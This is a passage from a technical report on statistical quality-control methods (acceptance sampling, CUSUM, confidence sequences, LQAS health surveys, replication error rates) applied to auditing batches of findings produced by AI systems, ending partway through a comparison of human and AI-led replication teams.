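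But the rules are slow to take effect. If the error rate rose to 10%, the laboratory would inspect an average of 6.8 batches before switching to tightened inspection. It would then typically inspect about nine more before the fifth failure ended sampling. A simpler scheme in *Attribute Sampling Plans* tightens inspection after any failed batch and relaxes it after any batch that passes. This scheme reacts sooner, but with the same two limits it accepts 58% of batches at an error rate of 10%.

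ISO intends its scheme for a long series of batches from one producer using one production process, and tells users to apply it separately to each process. If the laboratory receives one batch a month and the model changes about every two months, as deepseek-chat did, each version will be replaced before the rules have had time to work. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen batches from producers with a good record. Skipping batches would be risky if the model can change without notice, because a skipped batch might be the first from a new version.

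### Control charts and cumulative sums

The laboratory can decide whether to accept a batch separately from checking whether the system has changed. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, explains that acceptance sampling was meant to screen products, while Walter Shewhart's control charts were meant to warn when a process deteriorates.

The laboratory could chart the number of failures in each sample. At an error rate of 5%, the average is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 1.34. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 5.9 failures, so six failures would raise an alarm.

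With a control chart of this kind, the laboratory checks each sample separately, so it would miss the series of batches with four failures each. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses. The laboratory starts at zero, and after each batch it adds the number of failures and subtracts three, which is between the 1.9 expected at an error rate of 5% and the 3.8 expected at 10%. If the total falls below zero, the laboratory resets it to zero. If the total reaches four, the laboratory investigates. Four failures in each of four batches would give totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the laboratory would investigate after the fourth batch even though all four had passed.

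The next table gives the average number of batches before each rule leads to action.

| Rule | Still 5% (false alarm) | Rise to 10% | Rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a batch with 5 or more failures | 25 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Control chart, alarm at 6 failures | 92 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Cumulative sum, alarm at 4 | 144 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Switch from normal to tightened inspection | 193 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

The cumulative sum gives fewer false alarms than the control chart and detects a rise to 10% sooner. The acceptance rule is the fastest, but only because it gives false alarms much more often. With 38 replications per batch, no rule in the table detects a doubling of the error rate within two batches on average.

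### Intervals that allow continuous monitoring

A laboratory may prefer to track the error rate itself and update its estimate after every replication. An ordinary 95% confidence interval isn't suitable for this, because its guarantee applies to a sample size fixed in advance. If the laboratory recalculates the interval after every result and acts the first time the interval excludes 5%, it has many chances to be wrong. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) demonstrates this problem using a bound designed to give false alarms at most 10% of the time. The false alarm rate stayed within that limit when the bound was checked once, but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

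A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines it as a series of intervals that, with a probability of at least 95%, all contain the true value. The laboratory can therefore look at the data as often as it likes and stop whenever it wants.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version. After n checks, the interval extends on either side of the observed failure rate by

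√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π² × n²)

The formula spreads a total permitted error chance of 5% over all possible sample sizes. The δₙ add up to exactly 0.05 because the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6. This version gives an interval too wide to be useful here. After ten batches, with 19 failures in 380 replications, the interval runs from 0 to 19.5%.

The laboratory can get a narrower sequence from a general method in *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*. For each possible error rate p, it divides the average probability of the results over all error rates by their probability at p, and discards p if this ratio reaches 20. With r failures in n checks, this means keeping every p for which

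C(n, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ > 0.05 / (n + 1)

For the same 19 failures in 380, an interval that allows checking the results at any time runs from 1.9% to 10.1%. That allowance makes it nearly twice as wide as an ordinary interval, which would run from about 3% to 8%.

This sequence assumes a constant error rate, so the laboratory can't keep adding new results to old ones if the rate changes. If ten batches with 5% failures are followed by five with 10%, the combined failure rate is 6.7% and the interval still contains 5%. The laboratory should start a new sequence whenever it knows that the system has changed. If 10% of replications then fail, the new interval will exclude 5% after about 300 replications, or eight batches. The cumulative sum is faster, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The new sequence has at most a 5% probability of ever excluding the true rate.

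### Dodge's continuous plan

Dodge proposed a different approach in 1943 for factories whose products came off a conveyor belt one at a time. Hryniewicz describes two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random. When one is bad, return to step 1.

Suppose the laboratory replicates every finding until 30 in a row succeed, then one in ten. For a steady error rate p, the average share of findings that it replicates is

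F = f / [f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)ⁱ]

The average error rate after it has corrected the failures is p × (1 − F).

| Error rate before inspection | Share replicated | Error rate after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 34% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 72% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 99% | 0.2% |

The outgoing error rate never exceeds about 3.5%, whatever the steady incoming rate is. The plan also responds quickly to a sudden change. While the laboratory is replicating one finding in ten, nine wrong findings get through on average before it catches one. If the error rate has just risen to 10%, this takes about 100 findings, compared with 1,200 under the 38-check plan.

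This speed requires many replications. At an error rate of 5%, the laboratory would need to replicate about 136 of every 400 findings, more than three times its budget. It would also return to full replication about every 200 findings even if the system hadn't changed. Hryniewicz describes a later version by Dodge and Torrey that returns to full inspection only if a second bad item appears soon after the first. This version gives less protection against a sudden deterioration, so they proposed another that also checks the four items after the first bad one.

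### Guarantees that survive drift

Dodge's limit of 3.5% requires the process to be in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959), in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as a constant probability that each item is defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, although a different one. If k = 1/f, the limit is

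(k − 1) / (k + i)

We can find the worst case by imagining an opponent who knows which step the laboratory has reached. The opponent supplies only true findings during full replication, so the laboratory finishes that step after i checks. The opponent then supplies only false ones. With one finding in k checked, an average of k − 1 false findings get through before the laboratory catches one. Each cycle contains i + k findings on average, of which k − 1 are undetected errors. For the laboratory's plan, the limit is 9/40, or 22.5%, more than six times the limit for a steady system.

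Hryniewicz reports that critics considered this limit unrealistic because it describes an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. An AI system whose error rate changes for reasons unrelated to the inspection is unlikely to do as badly. But an operator who knows that the laboratory has reduced its checks to one finding in ten could submit less reliable work, so the laboratory should keep its current checking rate secret.

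Lowering the worst-case limit requires many more replications. To reduce it to 6% while still checking one finding in ten in the second step, the laboratory would have to wait for 140 successes in a row. With an error rate of 5%, such a run is so rare that the laboratory would replicate more than 99% of all findings.

Rectifying inspection of whole batches gives a comparable guarantee with less checking. The earlier calculation showed that the 38-check plan keeps the average outgoing error rate to at most about 6% when the system is steady. That limit also holds approximately if every batch has a different error rate, because the laboratory draws its random sample after the batch is complete, when the batch can no longer change in response to the inspection. Whatever a batch's error rate, the expected rate after inspection is no more than about 6%, and so is the average over any series of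 batches. The guarantee still depends on replicating rejected batches in full.

### When the results arrive too late

All these methods are less useful if replications are slow. Suppose the laboratory receives one batch a month, each set of replications takes three months, and the error rate rises to 10%. On average, the third batch will be the first one rejected, and the laboratory will find this out six months after the change. By then the system will have produced about 2,400 findings at the higher rate. Slow replications are an even bigger problem for Dodge's plan because, as in sequential sampling, each decision has to wait for the previous result.

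The model version being tested may also be unavailable by the time the results arrive. If a new version comes out about every two months, as with deepseek-chat, replications that take three months would normally finish after users can no longer choose the version tested. The results would still apply to the batch, but not to the current version.

Sometimes another company still offers the old model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. But a model can behave differently on another host. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models by default. If a laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model changes only when the laboratory changes it.

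Cheaper tests can give an earlier warning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* estimates that checking a model hourly would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. *RADE* (2026) recommends giving each new version a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set, and recording the share of requests whose outcome differs from the previous version's. Such tests can show that the system has changed, but only replications can show whether its findings have become less accurate. The tests are most useful for deciding when to start a new batch and spend more on replication.

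### Which old results still count

Suppose a new version of the system is introduced halfway through a batch, and the error rate rises from 5% to 15%. The batch as a whole has a 10% error rate, so it will probably pass, although most of the errors are in the second half. The laboratory should ask the operator to record the model version, prompts, tools, data sources and date for every finding, and end a batch when any of these changes materially.

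After each small update, the laboratory can give old results less weight rather than discard them, which would waste a lot of evidence. Suppose 19 of 380 replications failed for the old version and 5 of the first 20 have failed for the new one. With the uniform prior used earlier, the estimated error rate of the new version depends mostly on how much weight the old results get.

| Weight of each old replication | Estimated error rate, new version |
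|---|---|
| Full weight | 6.2% |
| One tenth | 13.2% |
| None | 27.3% |

Five failures among 20 new findings are evidence against giving the old results full weight. If the error rate were still 5%, five or more failures would occur in less than 0.3% of such samples. A laboratory should choose the weight before it sees the new results, because otherwise it could pick whichever estimate it prefers.

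The laboratory can also base its decision on a direct comparison of the two versions' findings. If both versions answer the same questions and give different findings for 4% of them, their error rates on those questions can differ by at most 4 percentage points, because identical findings are either both true or both false. The laboratory must compare the findings themselves. *RADE*'s measure compares only types of outcome, such as whether the system answered or abstained, so it can miss a change in an answer's content. Some disagreement is normal even within one version. When Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, the answers differed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for the other.

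If the new version gives the same finding on a question the laboratory has already tested by replication, the laboratory can reuse its earlier verdict. It then needs to replicate only the findings that differ and a random sample of findings on new questions. This is probably the cheapest way to evaluate an update, but it works only if the system's findings are specific enough to compare.

### Submitting the same batch again

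An operator can also exploit chance by resubmitting the same batch until it passes. If 20% of the findings in a batch of 400 are wrong and the laboratory draws a fresh sample each time, the batch has a 9% chance of passing on one attempt and a 37% chance of passing at least once in five. For a very large batch, the chance over five attempts is 40%.

The operator can get the same result without returning any old findings, by generating new batches until one passes. If the system's error rate stays at 20%, the chance of success within five attempts is again 40%. In a factory, each new batch requires materials and labour, but an AI system may produce another 400 findings for very little money, so rejection is a weaker deterrent.

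For a returned batch, the laboratory should add the new results to the old ones. After two samples from a batch with 20% wrong findings, it would expect about 15 failures in 76 checks, which is hard to mistake for a 5% error rate. For new batches from an unchanged system, it can make the plan stricter by allowing only two failures in 38 checks. The chance that at least one of five batches with 20% wrong findings passes then falls to about 6%, but a batch with 5% wrong findings would pass only 70% of the time.

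## The record in factories, health surveys and software

Since the 1980s, health agencies have used acceptance sampling, which they call lot quality assurance sampling (LQAS), to find areas where a programme is doing badly. The batch is a district or smaller area, the items are people, and a failure might be a child who has missed a vaccination. *Cluster designs to assess the prevalence of acute malnutrition* mentions a review that identified 805 such studies from 1984 to 2004. Because coverage can vary widely between areas, these surveys show how the method performs on uneven batches, although a vaccination is usually much easier to check than a research finding.

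### Nineteen people per area

Many of these surveys check only 19 people in each area. *New tools for evaluating LQAS survey designs* (Hund, 2014) describes one that tested whether mothers in seven areas of Nepal could correctly prepare oral rehydration solution, a treatment for children with diarrhoea. The target was for 65% of mothers to prepare it correctly, and the planners set a lower threshold of 35%. An area passed if no more than 9 of its 19 mothers prepared it incorrectly. An area at the target had an 8.7% chance of failing, and an area at the lower threshold had the same chance of passing. In the January 2000 survey, five areas passed with 0 to 7 errors each, and two failed with 10 and 12.

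The plan needs so few checks because its two thresholds are 30 percentage points apart. A laboratory could run 19 replications for each of two topics, but it would be unlikely to accept a topic if 35% of the findings were wrong. To guard against a 20% error rate with 19 checks, it could allow only one failure. A topic with 5% wrong findings would then fail about a quarter of the time.

### The dispute over what a pass means

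Rhoda and colleagues argued in *LQAS: User Beware* (2010) that the name "lot quality assurance sampling" (LQAS) had come to cover two different methods, one that followed the industrial theory and one that had spread through simple training manuals. They thought the second method's designs made it too easy for a health programme to look successful. Pagano and Valadez replied in *Understanding practical lot quality assurance sampling* (2010) that there was only one method, which uses two thresholds where an ordinary significance test has a single null hypothesis.

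Under the Nepal plan, an area where half the mothers succeed passes half the time, even though it is well short of the 65% target. The plan is therefore a lenient test of whether an area has met the target, but a reliable test of whether it is better than 35%.

Hund calculated how often each verdict would be right about the 65% target. The answer depends on how coverage varies across areas, so the calculation uses several assumptions, including these three.

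| Assumed coverage across areas | Passing areas truly above 65% | Failing areas truly below 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Every level equally likely | 69% | 99% |
| Like the 1999 survey, averaging about 52% | 24% | 99% |
| Same spread, average 15 points higher | 73% | 96% |

Under each assumption, at least 99% of the passing areas were above 35%.

The laboratory's plan has the same property. If the true error rates of its batches are spread evenly between 0 and 30%, about 61% of the batches that pass have more than 5% wrong findings, but only about 3% have more than 20%. If the laboratory publishes the verdict, it should say that the plan was designed to reject batches with 20% wrong findings, because readers may otherwise assume that "accepted" means 5% or less of the findings are wrong.

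*Interpreting results of cluster surveys in emergency settings* criticizes a nutrition survey for the opposite fault, too many false alarms. The survey checks 198 children and classifies an area as having at least 10% acute malnutrition if it finds more than 13 cases. The chance of wrongly giving an area this label is 30% if the true rate is 6%, 52% if it is 7%, and 72% if it is 8%. An agency might accept this if missing an emergency would be much worse than sending unneeded help. A laboratory could likewise accept many false rejections of findings about drug safety, but using an equally strict plan for every topic would waste a lot of good work.

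### Bayesian versions

*Bayes-LQAS* (Olives and Pagano, 2010) addresses the confusion by limiting the probability that a passing area really has coverage below the lower threshold and the probability that a failing area really has coverage above the upper one. These are the probabilities a manager wants to know after seeing the verdict. To calculate them, the planner needs a prior distribution of coverage across areas.

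Hund objects that nobody knows this distribution before the survey, and agencies often run a survey because they expect coverage to have changed. The prior helps to set the pass mark before the first interview, so the results can't correct a poor prior the way enough data can in many Bayesian analyses. Even a flat prior is a strong assumption, because it treats 2% and 60% coverage as equally plausible.

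Hund recommends keeping the classical plan but calculating the accuracy of its verdicts under several plausible priors. After the survey, the planners can estimate the distribution of quality from all the areas together. If five areas out of ten pass, there may be five good areas and five bad ones, or ten mediocre areas whose results differ mostly by luck. Managers should send help to particular areas in the first case and improve the whole programme in the second. A laboratory that has sampled ten batches must similarly choose between sorting them and asking the operator to fix the system.

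Ten batches may not be enough to tell which case applies. For the seven areas in Nepal, three methods gave estimates from 34% to 43% for the share of areas between the two thresholds. Hund warns that all three estimates are biased because the samples are small.

### Samples from a few villages

Travelling to 100 randomly chosen households across a district is expensive, so survey teams usually choose some villages or neighbourhoods and interview several people in each. *Whom and Where Are We Not Vaccinating?* describes such surveys after a meningitis vaccination campaign in Niger in 2010. The team sampled ten people in each of ten clusters per district, and accepted the district if at most 16 of the 100 were unvaccinated. The plan had coverage thresholds of 75% and 90% and error risks of at most 4% and 8%. If the 100 people had been sampled independently, both risks would have been about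 2%.

The higher figures allow for the design effect, assuming that coverage varies between clusters with a standard deviation of no more than 10 percentage points. Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015), in *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, simulated a smaller plan with the same thresholds, using six clusters of ten people and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the 60 people were sampled independently, a district at 90% coverage would fail 7% of the time and one at 75% would pass 5% of the time. In two of their three models, clustering raised these risks to about 14% and 8%. The third gave 7% and 17%, a difference they attribute to rounding.

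Their models also differ in what stays constant when coverage changes. A method by Pezzoli and colleagues fixes the standard deviation between clusters, σ. Methods by Hedt and colleagues and by Hund and Pagano fix the correlation within clusters, ρ. For a failure rate p, the two are related by

ρ = σ² / [p × (1 − p)]

This makes a large difference when failures are rare. Suppose a laboratory checks ten findings from each run, and error rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The correlation is 0.06 if 20% of findings are wrong and 0.21 if 5% are, so the design effect rises from about 1.6 to 2.9. A laboratory that measured the correlation on a system with many errors and applied it to one with few would run too few replications. Hund and colleagues compared both assumptions with results from 61 vaccination surveys and concluded that neither fits.

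The limit of 10 points has also been hard to verify. In *Intervene before leaving*, a study of a vaccination campaign in Sierra Leone, the measured variation exceeded it in 4 of 20 areas for measles and 2 of 12 for yellow fever. But Hund and colleagues point out that small samples exaggerate the variation. Even if every cluster had exactly 90% coverage, samples of ten people would differ by chance with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. For m people per cluster and a measured standard deviation s, they estimate the true variation as

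σ² = [m × s² − p × (1 − p)] / (m − 1)

With 10% failures and ten people per cluster, a measured standard deviation of 12 points in failure rates between clusters would correspond to a true one of about 8 after removing chance variation. A laboratory that compares error rates between runs needs the same correction, or it may mistake chance variation for real differences between runs.

*The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* designs audits of the data that community health workers report in Rwanda. This use of clustered sampling is especially similar to checking research findings because each item is a recorded claim and one worker's errors may be related, just as several findings from one run may share a fault. However, the auditors can compare a report with other records or visit the household, while a new finding in genetics has no register of true answers to check it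 against.

### How accurate the verdicts were

A few studies have compared LQAS classifications with fuller information. *Performance of small cluster surveys and the clustered LQAS design* used data from a vaccination survey in Mali to simulate several plans. The plans always classified areas below the lower threshold correctly, and usually did so for areas above the upper one. All the mistakes would have led to unnecessary revaccination. A plan with ten clusters of five people per area would have needed 2,050 people in the district, about a third as many as the full survey. But the plans were not as accurate for areas between the thresholds, and managers still had to decide whether to revaccinate those areas.

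*Performance of the Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Method Compared to Surveillance* compares the method's verdicts with data from a surveillance system that tracks the population of Matlab, Bangladesh. The method was better at identifying adequate areas than inadequate ones. The researchers suggest that this was because coverage was high and few areas were inadequate. Similarly, a laboratory that tested its plan only on a good system would see too few bad batches to learn how often the plan catches them. The study also tested whether 17 field supervisors could apply the method themselves. Two didn't use it because they lacked time, and others had trouble counting households, selecting respondents and choosing thresholds.

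Near the end of the campaign in Sierra Leone, the surveys identified five areas with unacceptably low measles coverage and three with low yellow fever coverage, so the authorities could act before the vaccination teams left. Pezzoli and Kim (2013), in *Monitoring health interventions*, describe even faster checks during the last three days of a campaign in Niger. Each day, the team sampled 16 people from the health area with the lowest reported coverage over the previous two days. Because the team deliberately chose the worst areas, its results could guide vaccinators but couldn't measure the success of the whole campaign. Checks this fast are possible for reruns of research code but seldom for laboratory experiments.

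The Sierra Leone results also depended on what counted as proof of vaccination. Interviewers asked for a vaccination card, and fewer areas would have failed if they had accepted verbal reports. In later surveys that did accept verbal reports, every district but one was above the 75% threshold. Similarly, a batch of research findings could pass if the test is a rerun but fail if the test is an independent replication.

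These plans usually assume that the check is correct. *Adapting Lot Quality Assurance Sampling to accommodate imperfect diagnostic tests*, which designs a survey of COVID-19 antibodies among health workers in Haiti, finds that an imperfect test makes the risks of misclassification larger than the plan states. It derives a correction, but using it requires knowing how accurate the test is.

Some researchers use LQAS only to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile. *Guidelines for Field Surveys of the Quality of Medicines* suggests it as an economical first step before a randomized survey of outlets that sell poor-quality medicines. Its example rates are 5% for a good situation and 20% for a bad one, the same as in the laboratory's plan. The laboratory could also use its 38 replications this way and seek money for more only if the batch fails.

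### Why the US military retired its tables

The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-105 in February 1995, while it was replacing many military specifications with commercial ones. The cancellation notice, as later updated, refers buyers to two alternatives. ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, a civilian standard, continues the old approach, including plans that allow some failures. The department came to prefer MIL-STD-1916, issued in 1996, which encourages suppliers to prevent defects by controlling production instead of relying on inspection to find them. Under the standard's sampling plans for counting defects, inspectors accept a batch only if the sample has no failures.

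Critics of the old tables disliked accepting any defect rate. A column in the trade magazine Quality Digest points out that an acceptable rate of 1% means an average of five bad units in a box of 500. The objection is reasonable for a manufacturer that can make nearly perfect parts, but requiring a perfect sample doesn't necessarily protect the buyer better.

The stated purpose of AS9138, a 2018 aerospace standard whose plans also allow no failures, was to shift attention from the producer's risk to the consumer's. An article in Quality Digest (2018) defends the older MIL-STD-105 tables, arguing that they gave consumers better protection than most AS9138 plans at the error rates the plans were designed to reject.

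A plan that allows no failures can accept more bad batches than one that allows several, because it may use very few checks. If the laboratory replicated five findings and allowed no failures, it would accept a batch with 20% wrong findings 33% of the time. Its own plan allows four failures but accepts such a batch only about 10% of the time, because it checks 38 findings. If the laboratory kept the 38 checks and allowed no failures, it would almost never accept such a batch, but it would also reject 86% of batches at its acceptable error rate of 5%.

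MIL-STD-1916's emphasis on process control is easier to apply. A laboratory could, for example, ask the operator to run automatic tests for data leakage. But a factory can often measure the quality of its parts directly during production, so its control charts show whether the parts are good. An AI system's logs may show that it followed the same procedure every time, even if that procedure consistently leads to wrong conclusions.

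### A capability index for AI products

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, apply ideas from industrial quality control to AI products. Their method has four steps:

1. Agree on a minimum level of performance with the people responsible for the product.
2. Draw a random sample that represents each type of case in its real proportion.
3. Estimate a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which here means drawing 1,000 new samples from the original results, with replacement, and recalculating the performance each time.
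4. Calculate a capability index from the average and the interval.

For a minimum requirement, the index is

(average − minimum) / (average − lower end of the interval)

An index above 1 means the whole interval is above the minimum. The researchers call a value above 2 excellent. They tried the method on a system that estimates free deck space on offshore oil platforms from photographs, and on one that detects credit card fraud.

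| | Deck space | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum required | 70% of images correct | 98% of frauds detected |
| Result | 35 of 42 (83%) | 8,951 of 9,033 (99.1%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Capability index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

The first result amounts to a sampling plan with 42 checks and at most 7 failures. The deck-space system had exactly 7, and one more would have moved the lower end of the interval to about 69%, below the minimum. A system that was right only 70% of the time would pass this plan about 4% of the time, so the consumer's risk is low. But a system whose true accuracy was 83%, the rate observed here, would pass only about 60% of the time. The method doesn't limit the producer's risk, so a team using it should calculate that risk before choosing the sample size.

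The index also depends on how many cases the team checks. If the team had checked four times as many images and the deck-space system had been right on the same share, the interval would have been about half as wide and the index about 2.2. The system's rating would have risen from barely adequate to excellent without any improvement in the system. The traditional capability index uses the standard deviation of the process itself, which does not shrink as the inspector measures more parts.

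With 9,033 frauds, the fraud interval should be only about a third as wide as the published one, which would raise the index above 5. The published interval would fit a sample of about 1,100 frauds, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The chosen requirement also leaves out false alarms, so the index was unaffected even though more than half of the transactions the system flagged were legitimate.

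For research findings, the bootstrap has a more basic problem when there are no failures. If all 38 replications succeed, every new sample drawn from them will also contain no failures. The interval then shrinks to a single point at 100% and the index requires division by zero, although the true error rate could still be as high as 7.6%. The binomial formula works better for small samples with few failures.

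The study provides little evidence about uneven batches. Albertini and colleagues report that experts considered the 42 deck images representative, but they don't describe a random draw. The errors occurred in difficult conditions, such as shadow, fog on the camera, or containers the same colour as the deck. An operator in a foggier place could therefore get results much worse than 83%, just as an ecologist could from a batch with mostly sound genetics findings.

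Both products were already in use, and the study did not check whether the index predicted their later performance. The other evidence comes from interviews with four AI specialists, who considered the method useful. Two of them worked on the products and had supplied the data. One of the independent specialists asked what the index adds when performance is obviously far above or below the minimum.

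The first step is the most useful for a laboratory, because the people who rely on the findings must set a limit before they see the results. Agreeing on that limit may be harder in research, because a laboratory must first agree on what kind of replication would show that a finding is wrong. In both companies, the team could compare the system's answers with an expert's measurement or a record of actual fraud.

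## Tests of the checkers: how often replication gives the wrong verdict

Industrial sampling tables assume that the inspector's gauge is reliable. A replication can fail a true finding because its sample is too small, the analyst makes a mistake, or relevant conditions have changed. It can also pass a false finding by luck or by repeating the original error. Researchers have measured some of these error rates, mostly in social science and machine learning, and several are high enough to make the laboratory's 38-check plan useless as it stands.

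### What inspection error does to the plan

Let p be the true error rate, d the chance that a false finding fails its replication, and a the chance that a true finding fails. False findings make up a share p of the total and true ones make up the rest, so

observed failure rate = p × d + (1 − p) × a

Suppose each replication has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a false finding has a 5% chance of passing. Then a true finding fails 20% of the time (a = 0.20) and a false one fails 95% of the time (d = 0.95). If 5% of the system's findings are false, the observed failure rate is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.20, or about 24%, and four fifths of the findings that fail are true.

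The laboratory would then expect nine failures among its 38 checks, but its plan allows only four. The chance of accepting this good batch would fall from 96% to about 3%. Even if the system never made a mistake, a fifth of its findings would fail the check, and the laboratory would reject nine batches out of ten.

Allowing more failures solves only part of the problem. With these replications, a batch with 20% wrong findings has a 35% failure rate, so the laboratory has to distinguish failure rates of 24% and 35%, instead of 5% and 20%. The gap is smaller, and the number of failures varies more by chance when the failure rate is closer to 50%. The next table keeps the 5% chance that a false finding passes, except in the first row, where every verdict is right. The last column uses an approximation that brings the producer's and consumer's risks close to 5% and 10%.

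| Chance that a true finding passes | Failures if 5% are wrong | Failures if 20% are wrong | 38-check plan accepts a batch with 5% wrong | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 96% | 38 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 23% | 71% | about 60 |
| 90% | 14.3% | 27% | 35% | about 80 |
| 80% | 23.8% | 35% | 3% | about 136 |

The plan in the bottom row allows 40 failures in 136 checks. For a batch of only 400, the number of checks drops to about 125, which is still three times the laboratory's budget. With 40 replications, the laboratory could allow 11 failures, but it would reject about one good batch in five and accept about one bad batch in five.

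The laboratory would do better to repeat failed replications and count a finding as wrong only if it fails twice. If the two attempts are independent, a true finding fails both 4% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. The laboratory could check 65 findings and allow up to 9 double failures, which would take 80 to 90 replications in all. But the second attempt helps only if the first failed by chance. If both teams use the same unsuitable protocol, a true finding will probably fail both times.

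### Correcting the failure rate

The formula above can be solved for p, which gives an estimate of the true error rate:

p = (observed failure rate − a) / (d − a)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The planners of the antibody survey in Haiti had the same kind of problem.

Suppose 10 of 40 replications fail. With a at 0.20 and d at 0.95, the estimated error rate is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. Its standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. Dividing by d − a multiplies the sampling error by about 1.3 here, and would multiply it by 5 if d were 0.6 and a were 0.4. If false findings fail as often as true ones, the denominator is zero and the replications provide no information about the error rate.

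The correction works only if the laboratory knows a and d. Suppose it assumes that true findings fail 20% of the time and estimates an error rate of 6.7%. If true findings actually fail 15% of the time, the estimate should be 12.5%. If they fail 25% of the time, it should be zero, and at 30% the formula gives a negative error rate. More replications reduce the sampling error but do not reduce the error from a wrong assumption. When most findings are true, a matters much more than d, because it applies to nearly every check.

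Researchers usually estimate *a*, the chance that a replication misses a real effect, from a power calculation, which can be far too optimistic. Replication teams typically choose a sample large enough to detect an effect of the size originally published. Published effects tend to be exaggerated because results inflated by chance are more likely to reach statistical significance. If a replication has 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25 but the true correlation is 0.10, its real power is about 44%. A laboratory relying on the original calculation would put *a* below 1% when it is really about 56%.

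### Human research under replication

Those correlations come from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), the largest project of this kind, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. It began in 2019 and grew to include 865 researchers (The New York Times, 2026). As part of SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. The teams used original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance.

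Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated with a statistically significant result in the original direction. The success rate is 49.3% when each paper is given equal weight. Equal weight for each claim would be right if claims within a paper succeeded or failed independently, and equal weight for each paper if they always succeeded or failed together. A laboratory that samples several findings from one run also has to choose whether to weight findings or runs equally.

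Tyner and colleagues' replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, but the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. This fall probably comes partly from claims with no real effect and partly from real effects that the original papers overstated. The estimated share of wrong papers therefore depends on how often true claims fail to replicate. If false claims pass 5% of the time, a failure rate of 50.7% implies that 53% of the papers were wrong if true claims pass 99% of the time, 41% if they pass 80%, and 19% if they pass 60%.

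In 98 of the failures, the replication found no significant effect, and in the other 24 it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Low power can easily produce the first result, but the second is much harder to explain that way. A laboratory should record which of these happened, even if its plan counts both as failures.

Tyner and colleagues also compared 13 ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from combining the original and new data, which counts the original result toward its own confirmation. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval, which can fail a finding because the effect was stronger the second time. A batch could therefore show a failure rate of 25% or 71% depending on the test, so the laboratory has to choose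 one before it sees any results.

Analysts can disagree even when they use the same data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered 100 studies, and at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data behind one claim from each. *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* gives the totals as 457 analysts and 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave a result within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The figure rose to 57% when the tolerance was widened to 0.2, and 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion.

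So if the laboratory hires one analyst to recheck a finding, there may be about a one in four chance that the analyst disagrees with it. This 26% disagreement rate isn't the inspection error rate, since some of the original conclusions were presumably wrong. But when analysts disagree about the same claim, at least one of them is wrong. The laboratory could reduce this kind of error by specifying the analysis in advance, although it would then learn less about whether the finding depends on that analysis.

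Reruns leave less room for judgement, and they agree more often. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, randomly sampled 600 papers from 62 journals. According to The New York Times, the team could use the original code and data for 143 papers, and about 9% of the results were completely different while another 14% were only roughly the same. When the team had to write its own code, it got exactly the same result less than half the time.

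### Human and AI teams on the same task

These SCORE results combine errors in the original papers with errors in the checks. To separate the two, someone has to give the checkers results whose status is already known. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, a randomized experiment with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to rerun selected results from a social science paper, look for coding errors and propose further tests. The organizers had already reproduced the selected results, so a team that couldn't reproduce them had made an inspection error.

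Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, had to leave the work to ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, code or data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reran the results successfully | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to success | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

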